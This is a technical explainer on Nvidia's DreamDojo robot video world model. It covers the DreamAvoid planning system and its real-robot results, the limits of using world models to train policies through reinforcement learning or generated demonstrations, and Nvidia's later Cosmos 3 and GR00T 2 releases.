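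In the pilot, the researchers also worked around DreamDojo's single-camera limit by placing the main view and the two wrist views in a 2 × 2 grid, leaving the fourth square black, and training DreamDojo on the combined image. Each view then has fewer pixels, which may matter when the task depends on a gap of a few millimetres.

### Deciding when to predict

A small network called the trigger determines when the robot should plan. Like Nvidia's value model, it uses features from a frozen DINOv2. It combines recent camera images with the robot's joint positions and outputs a score between 0 and 1. The robot checks the score once a second and starts a round of planning if it is 0.5 or higher. Each stage of a task can start only one round, so the robot doesn't keep stopping while the score stays high.

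Gemini supplied the training labels by marking the start of the critical phase in at least 100 videos per task. Since nobody can say exactly which frame that is, the label rises gradually:

y(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(t − t₀)/5))

Here t is the frame number and t₀ is the frame Gemini marked. The label is 0.5 at that frame, 0.73 five frames later and 0.88 ten frames (a third of a second) later.

On 80 videos held out from training, the trigger caught 76 of the 80 critical phases. It fired 82 times, 6 of them outside the marked period. Lowering the threshold to 0.3 would catch 79 phases, but with 14 firings outside the marked period. Because Gemini also marked the test videos, these figures measure how well the trigger agrees with Gemini and would not reveal a dangerous moment that Gemini had overlooked.

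### Producing and scoring eight candidates

Nvidia's planner gets its variety from different checkpoints. DreamAvoid gets it from a single policy. π0.5 produces actions in much the same way that DreamDojo produces video, by starting from random noise u and moving it step by step towards a sensible action sequence. In normal use, the starting noise fixes the result:

du = v(u, ρ) dρ

where ρ runs from 0 to 1 and v is the direction the policy has learned. DreamAvoid adds fresh noise along the way:

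du = v(u, ρ) dρ + σ dw

Here dw is a small random push and σ sets its size, between 0.05 and 0.1 depending on the task. The policy pulls the sequence towards actions it has learned, while the pushes make the results vary. The robot repeats this eight times to get eight candidates, each with 50 actions, or 1.67 seconds of movement.

A distilled 2B DreamDojo, which the researchers had adapted to their robot, predicts a video for each candidate action sequence. The value model then estimates how much closer the task will be to completion when the video ends. The researchers trained the value model using Robometer, a general model that rates a robot's progress on a scale from 0 to 1. An action sequence that takes the task from 0.60 to 0.75 has a correct value of 0.15. One that causes an irreversible failure, such as dropping the charger, gets −1.

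The value model trained on real videos and on DreamDojo's predictions of the same actions, both with the value from the real outcome. This gets it used to the blur and small faults in generated video. Its loss has a part that penalises wrong values and another that compares pairs. If candidate i is truly better than candidate j, the second part is

max(0, α(z(i) − z(j)) − (v(i) − v(j)))

where z is the correct value, v is the predicted value and α is a constant. The penalty is zero once the predicted gap between the two candidates is at least α times the true gap. This suits planning, since the robot only needs to know which candidate is best.

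### Learning from the robot's own failures

Human demonstrations contain few failures, so the researchers collected some with the robot. They first trained the whole system on demonstrations and ran it on the robot. This early version was too optimistic and sometimes chose risky actions, so the team was able to record failures and attempts that only just succeeded. They then trained DreamDojo and the value model on both these recordings and the demonstrations. They left the policy unchanged.

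Each training batch for the value model consisted of 40 percent failures and close calls, 20 percent final moments of successful attempts, and 40 percent routine progress. With ordinary random sampling, nearly every example would have been routine.

### Results on four delicate tasks

The researchers tested the system on a two-armed AgileX robot with 40 trials per task for each method. They compared it with π0.5 alone and with GPC-RANK, an earlier method that also ranks candidate actions in a world model but does so throughout the task. *DreamAvoid* reports these success rates:

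| Task | π0.5 alone | GPC-RANK | DreamAvoid without failure data | Full DreamAvoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Putting a paper cup into a sleeve | 62.5% | 60.0% | 82.5% | 90.0% |
| Plugging in a charger | 47.5% | 55.0% | 60.0% | 67.5% |
| Opening a spray bottle's cap | 55.0% | 67.5% | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| Inserting a screw into a hole | 30.0% | 35.0% | 45.0% | 52.5% |
| Average | 48.8% | 54.4% | 66.9% | 72.5% |

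The gain of nearly 24 points over π0.5 is the best evidence so far that DreamDojo can improve a real robot's performance. The comparison used 160 trials per method, the gain appeared on all four tasks, and chance alone would produce a gap this large about seven times in a million.

The contribution of the failure data is less certain. Successes rose with it from 107 to 116, or 5.6 percentage points, but the researchers' test gives p = 0.25, so a difference this large could easily occur by chance even if the data had no effect. DreamDojo and the value model both trained on the failures, so the result also can't show whether DreamDojo's videos became more realistic.

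The 18-point lead over GPC-RANK is unlikely to be due to chance, but it doesn't prove that DreamDojo is the better world model. GPC-RANK also differs from DreamAvoid in how it produces and scores candidates and in how often it plans. No version of DreamAvoid used another world model or a DreamDojo without human-video pretraining, so it is unknown how much the 44,000 hours of human video contributed.

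### What each part contributes

Two more experiments on the same tasks each replaced one part of the system. In one, the robot chose at random from the eight candidates, and its average success fell from 72.5 to 45.0 percent, slightly below π0.5 alone. The candidates were therefore no better on average than the policy's usual actions, and nearly all the benefit came from how the system chose among them.

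DreamDojo's video may not be solely responsible for the choice. The value model also receives the current image and the candidate's actions, so it could have learned to recognise some bad actions from these alone. Testing a version without the video would have settled this. The charger pilot makes it likely that the video helps, although Gemini was the judge in that pilot.

In the other experiment, the researchers kept the full scoring system but had π0.5 produce the eight candidates in its normal way, with different starting noise and no pushes along the way. Average success was 57.5 percent, 15 points lower, probably because the normal candidates were too similar. The formula above predicts little gain from planning in that case.

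The remaining failures also suggest that the candidate actions are now the main limit. The full system failed in 44 trials. In two, the trigger fired too late or not at all. In 36 of the other 42, the value model had already given the chosen action a bad score, but the robot carried it out because it always uses the best-scoring candidate, and the other seven scored even worse.

The robot might do better if it backed away and tried again when every candidate action scored badly. That depends on how many successful actions also get bad scores, which the researchers didn't measure because they checked only failed trials. If the value model often scores good actions too low, the robot would keep retreating from attempts that would have succeeded.

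In the last six failures, the value model accepted an action that went wrong. They involved details such as a screw tip slightly off its hole, a plug hitting the edge of the socket, or a gripper slipping on the cap. In most of these cases, the predicted video didn't show the point of contact clearly enough.

### Smaller gains in simulation

DreamAvoid helped less on standard simulated tasks. On LIBERO, where π0.5 already succeeded 96.5 percent of the time, the rate rose to 97.8 percent, which could be chance. On SimplerEnv, with Nvidia's GR00T N1.6 as the policy, success rose from 59.9 to 63.6 percent on one set of tasks and from 76.4 to 80.7 percent on another, each with at least 1,000 trials.

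Planning raised the average success rate on eight two-armed tasks in RoboTwin 2.0 from 66.3 to 70.8 percent, but the results varied widely. The success rate for placing a stapler on a pad rose from 33 to 51 percent, while the rate for hanging up a mug fell from 30 to 19 percent. Planning can evidently make a robot worse at some tasks, so a developer should test it on each one.

Three differences could explain the smaller gains. On LIBERO and SimplerEnv, the robot chose from four candidates instead of eight, and the sequences were 10 to 16 actions long instead of 50. The researchers had also picked the four real tasks because small errors ruin them, so there were more failures for planning to prevent.

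### The cost of stopping to plan

Each round of planning takes about 2.1 seconds on an RTX 4090 graphics card, almost all of it spent generating video. The robot holds its position while it waits. It plans one to three times per attempt, which adds roughly 2 to 6 seconds to an attempt that otherwise lasts 10 to 16 seconds. GPC-RANK takes 0.7 seconds per round but plans 12 to 20 times, for a total of 8 to 14 seconds. The researchers estimated these totals from the time per round and did not time whole attempts.

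The 2.1-second figure may be too low for a single card. The researchers say it takes 2 seconds to generate one 13-frame video, but also 2 seconds to generate the videos for all eight candidates. Both can be true only if the eight videos are generated in parallel with almost no slowdown, for example on several cards. If one card generated them one after another, a round would take about 16 seconds.

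A 2-second pause does little harm when the scene stays still, as with a charger held in front of its socket. But DreamDojo predicts from an image taken before the pause, so if a cup rolls or someone moves a box in the meantime, the robot carries out an action chosen for the earlier scene.

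## What has been shown about training policies

Gao and colleagues did not train a policy inside DreamDojo. They used it to score policies, help a robot choose between actions, and let a person control a virtual robot. The fruit-packing policy they tested was trained on recordings of the real AgiBot robot, not on DreamDojo's predictions.

DreamDojo was trained on human videos to make predictions, and it can't control a robot without a policy. Some press coverage suggests otherwise. VentureBeat introduced it as a system "designed to teach robots how to interact with the physical world" and wrote that it lets robots learn by observation before they touch an object. The same article named simulation as the most immediate benefit for companies, which is closer to what the team tested.

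In the DreamDojo abstract, Gao and colleagues list teleoperation, policy evaluation and planning as applications. They mention reinforcement learning only as something other groups have done with world models.

A world model could help train a policy in three ways: by letting it practise, by generating demonstrations for it, or by letting a person record demonstrations on a virtual robot. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a policy trained with DreamDojo in either of the first two ways. *DreamAvoid*, the most successful use of DreamDojo on a real robot, left the robot's policy unchanged.

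### Practising inside the model

In reinforcement learning, a policy learns from its own attempts at a task. With a world model, the attempts take place in predicted video:

1. The policy starts from a real image and attempts the task several times, with some randomness so that the attempts differ.
2. The world model predicts what each attempt would look like.
3. A reward model scores the predicted videos.
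4. Training raises the probability of the actions in attempts that scored above the group's average and lowers it for the rest.

A common version is GRPO (group relative policy optimisation). It gives attempt i an advantage

A(i) = (R(i) − mean of R) / (standard deviation of R)

where R is the reward and the mean and standard deviation cover all attempts in the group. Suppose 4 of 16 attempts would succeed on the real robot, and the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure. Each success then has an advantage of 1.73 and each failure −0.58.

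If the world model shows 9 of the 12 failures as successes, all 13 apparent successes get an advantage of 0.48, so training reinforces the nine failures as strongly as the four real successes. That 75 percent error rate is close to the 77 percent that MiraBench measured for the 2B model with spoiled actions. If all 16 attempts appear to succeed, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing.

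Optimism bias is therefore more harmful in training than in policy evaluation, where inflated success rates can still rank policies correctly. If false successes were spread evenly over all failures, they would mainly slow training down. But if DreamDojo consistently shows a gripper closing on a cup when it should miss by two centimetres, training gives the policy no signal for correcting its aim.

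The policy also changes as it learns, and its new actions may lead to situations the world model has never been trained on. According to the survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), a fixed simulator fails most often in those situations. One method it describes, World-VLA-Loop, therefore adds the updated policy's runs to the world model's training data. *VLAW* (2026) also alternates between training the policy and training the world model, using real runs labelled as successes or failures. This kind of training therefore still needs a robot, though for fewer trials.

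DreamDojo has no reward model, but this is probably the easiest gap to fill. Nvidia's team and DreamAvoid both trained networks to score DreamDojo's videos for planning, and a developer could try using one of these networks as the reward model.

The single camera is a bigger obstacle, because many current policies use several cameras. *WoVR+* (2026) describes a redesign of an existing reinforcement learning system for such policies, including changes to the world model.

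DreamDojo's distilled student model would need about 74 seconds on an H100 to predict one 80-second fruit-packing attempt, or 20 minutes for a group of 16. If training required 1,000 groups, prediction alone would take about two weeks on one H100, or most of a day on 16. The full model would take four times as long.

### What a full test looks like

*SafeDojo* (2026), from Peking University and four other institutions, reports carrying out the whole procedure with another world model. Despite the similar name, that model is built on Wan 2.2, a general video model, not on DreamDojo.

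They wanted to train a robot arm to finish its tasks without hitting obstacles. They started with OpenVLA-OFT, a policy already trained on collision-free demonstrations. For each set of four tasks, they trained the world model on 1,500 simulated runs, half of which contained collisions. The policy then made attempts in groups of 16 in video predicted by the world model.

Two networks scored each attempt. One judged from the predicted frames whether the task was succeeding, and the other estimated the chance of hitting an obstacle at each step. The researchers calculated a separate advantage for each score and combined them:

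A = A_reward − η · A_cost

During training, each update adds 0.05 · (c − 0.2) to the weight η, where c is the group's average collision cost, but η can't fall below zero. An average cost of 0.4 raises η by 0.01, so collisions count for slightly more in the next update. When the average cost is below 0.2, η shrinks and collisions count for less relative to the task.

The researchers then tested the policy outside the world model. On simulated tasks with an obstacle near the target, it finished without a collision 8.25 percentage points more often than the best of six alternatives. When the obstacles were farther away, an arrangement it had not trained on, it only roughly matched the best method that had trained without a world model. On a real Franka arm, it had the best average results over five tasks.

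This is good evidence that practice in predicted video can improve a policy. However, the 8.25 points don't measure the effect of the world model alone, because two of the six alternatives also trained in a world model and SafeDojo, unlike them, has a collision penalty.

For anyone attempting this with DreamDojo, the number of failures in the world model's training data matters. SafeDojo's failures came from a simulator, where collisions cause no physical damage. *DreamX-Phi 1.0* (2026) describes another robot world model, whose developers deliberately kept failed attempts in the training data. The model placed first on one track of the WorldArena 2.0 Challenge, a competition for such models, and tied for second on another. These rankings don't measure how much a policy would gain from training in the model.

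### Generating demonstrations

Most robot policies learn by imitating demonstrations, which are videos paired with the actions that produced them. A world model could also help by producing more demonstrations. DreamGen, described in the survey *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026), generates a video of a robot doing something new in a new place. A second network then infers the actions from the video, and the policy trains on both.

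DreamDojo does the reverse, generating video from actions. The actions don't have to be inferred, but a developer has to supply them, for example from existing demonstrations. The developer could edit the background of the first image, as Nvidia's team did for its tests of new scenes, and replay the recorded actions. The policy could then train on the same grasp in many different kitchens.

Replaying a recorded grasp won't work if the cup has moved. For new layouts, the developer could let the policy attempt the task inside DreamDojo and keep the attempts that appear to succeed. But if the policy would really succeed 30 percent of the time and DreamDojo shows half of its failures as successes, the developer would keep 65 of every 100 attempts, and 35 of those would be failures.

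Poor action following would also spoil the examples. If the video shows the hand closing on a cup when the commands would actually make it miss, the policy learns to send those commands whenever it sees a cup in that position. According to the survey, generated examples in general help only if the video matches the actions and suits the robot's body.

*RoboDream* (2026) adapted Cosmos-Predict2, the predecessor of DreamDojo's starting model, to generate training data for a Franka arm. The comparison used four everyday tasks, such as putting a marker in a bowl, with 20 real trials per policy. At a success rate near 50 percent, the standard error is about 11 percentage points, so only a large benefit would be clear on any one task.

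### Recording demonstrations on a virtual robot

Nvidia's team came closest to the third approach when it controlled a virtual G1 robot live. Saving the commands with the predicted frames would have produced demonstrations in the usual format, but the team did not report training a policy on such demonstrations.

Each demonstration would take the operator as long as it does with a real robot, but it would not require the robot, the objects or someone to reset the scene. An operator could also practise in a hundred different kitchens in one afternoon, if DreamDojo predicts them well enough.

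As with generated demonstrations, the commands have to work on the real robot, and commands that corrected for the model's errors may fail there. Before training anything, a developer could check for this by replaying a few dozen recorded command sequences on the real robot from the same starting scenes and counting how many succeed.

*RoboDream* also tests prop-free teleoperation, in which an operator moves the robot without the objects and the model adds them to the video. The arm's movement is real, and the model predicts only the objects' response. This could suit DreamDojo better, since the robot in its generated video often strays from its commands, but it would need a model that takes the arm's appearance as an input.

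### Policies trained on DreamDojo's latent actions

The most direct evidence on policy training involves only one part of DreamDojo, the network that infers latent actions from pairs of video frames. A policy can learn from human video by predicting the next latent action from a frame. It later learns to turn these predictions into commands for a particular robot, and no world model runs at any stage.

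*Causally Debiased Latent Action Model for Embodied Action-Conditioned World Models* tested this with X-VLA, an open robot policy. It used DreamDojo's original latent actions and the paper's own repaired version, CD-LAM, which encodes less of the background and camera movement. All the tests were in simulation, on LIBERO, LIBERO-Plus and RoboTwin. LIBERO-Plus has 10,030 variants of the LIBERO tasks, with changes such as new lighting, camera positions and object layouts. The RoboTwin tasks used either clean or randomised scenes. The table gives success rates in percent.

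| Policy | LIBERO | LIBERO-Plus | RoboTwin, clean | RoboTwin, randomised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain X-VLA | 98.05 | 69.74 | 85.67 | 25.00 |
| With DreamDojo's latent actions | 95.72 | 75.69 | 84.00 | 28.83 |
| With repaired latent actions | 96.30 | 78.25 | 86.67 | 33.83 |

Compared with plain X-VLA, DreamDojo's latent actions seem to lower scores by 2 points on the standard LIBERO tasks and raise them by 6 on LIBERO-Plus, where conditions change, but the policies were not trained and evaluated in the same way. The researchers downloaded X-VLA's official checkpoint and evaluated it once. The other two policies started from scratch, learned from 700,695 clips of human video and then trained on LIBERO with three random seeds. They also used a different action format and, unlike the official checkpoint, trained on altered camera images.

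The altered images alone could explain the lead on LIBERO-Plus. The policy with DreamDojo's latent actions succeeded on 92.5 percent of the variants with a new camera position, which make up 16 percent of the benchmark. If plain X-VLA succeeded on about 55 percent of those, they would account for the whole 6-point difference. The researchers don't report plain X-VLA's score for each type of change, so readers can't check this. A fair comparison would be with a policy trained with the same images and settings but without latent actions.

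The policies in the RoboTwin comparison were more closely matched. All three started from the same pretrained X-VLA weights and finished with the same training on 50 clean demonstrations per task. In between, the two latent-action policies, but not plain X-VLA, were trained for an extra 20,000 updates on human videos and 31 robot datasets. Any benefit could therefore come from the extra robot data, which included real commands, rather than from the latent actions.

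The benefit is also uncertain. In randomised scenes, DreamDojo's latent actions raised the number of successes from 150 to 173 out of 600, an increase of about 1.5 standard errors if the trials are treated as independent. Success rates on most of the 12 tasks barely changed or fell. The rate for opening a laptop rose from 38 to 62 percent, and the rates for two other tasks rose by 14 and 18 percentage points. Without those three tasks, the average would have fallen slightly. The researchers trained each policy only once, so the gains might appear on different tasks in another run.

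The evidence for the repair's effect is much stronger, because the two latent-action policies were trained on the same data in the same way for each benchmark. On LIBERO-Plus, the repaired version scored higher with all three seeds, by an average of 2.6 points. Its largest gains came with new object layouts and backgrounds, which fits the idea that the original latent actions contain too much information about the scene. On RoboTwin's randomised scenes, it scored 5 points higher than the original (95 percent confidence interval 1.8 to 8.2). The repaired network is therefore the better starting point for pretraining a policy this way.

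### What Nvidia released next

Nvidia has since released newer models for simulating and controlling robots. On 5 November 2026, Joshi announced the Cosmos 3 models for interactive simulation. *Cosmos 3 splits physics simulation from rendering* (O'Shei, 2026) describes four models with 16 billion parameters each. Sim-Bimanual is the closest to DreamDojo and predicts video from 59 control values for a two-armed robot. Like DreamDojo's student model, it generates video in four denoising steps and learned partly from its own output.

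Another of the four, Sim-Transfer, uses a conventional simulator for the physics and only turns the result into realistic camera images. This could avoid much of the optimism bias, since the simulator determines whether a grasp holds. O'Shei considers it far more reliable for testing policies, though he gives no measurements. He says the real test is whether policies trained on the generated video work on physical robots.

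Four days later, Nvidia introduced GR00T 2, a world action model, which can both predict the future and output the robot's actions, so the video model itself acts as the policy. Nvidia trained it on robot and human data, including 100,000 hours of first-person human video, more than twice as much as DreamDojo had. *Practice Makes Precise* (Docca, 2026) reports that GR00T 2 averaged 71 percent success over 50 tasks after one demonstration of each, and 95 percent after five. Without any demonstrations, it completed 40 of the 50 tasks at least once, which is a lenient measure if it had several tries.

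Docca and Nvidia, in a press release of 1 December, both describe GR00T 2 as built on Cosmos, and neither description mentions DreamDojo. Qianli Ma and Chen-Hsuan Lin are named on both the announcement of the Cosmos 3 simulation models and the DreamDojo paper. This overlap makes some influence likely, but it doesn't show that Nvidia reused DreamDojo's weights or data.

MicroAGI, a robotics company and early user of GR00T 2, trained the model further with reinforcement learning to swap Ethernet cables with a YAM arm. It ran this training in Isaac Lab, Nvidia's physics simulator.
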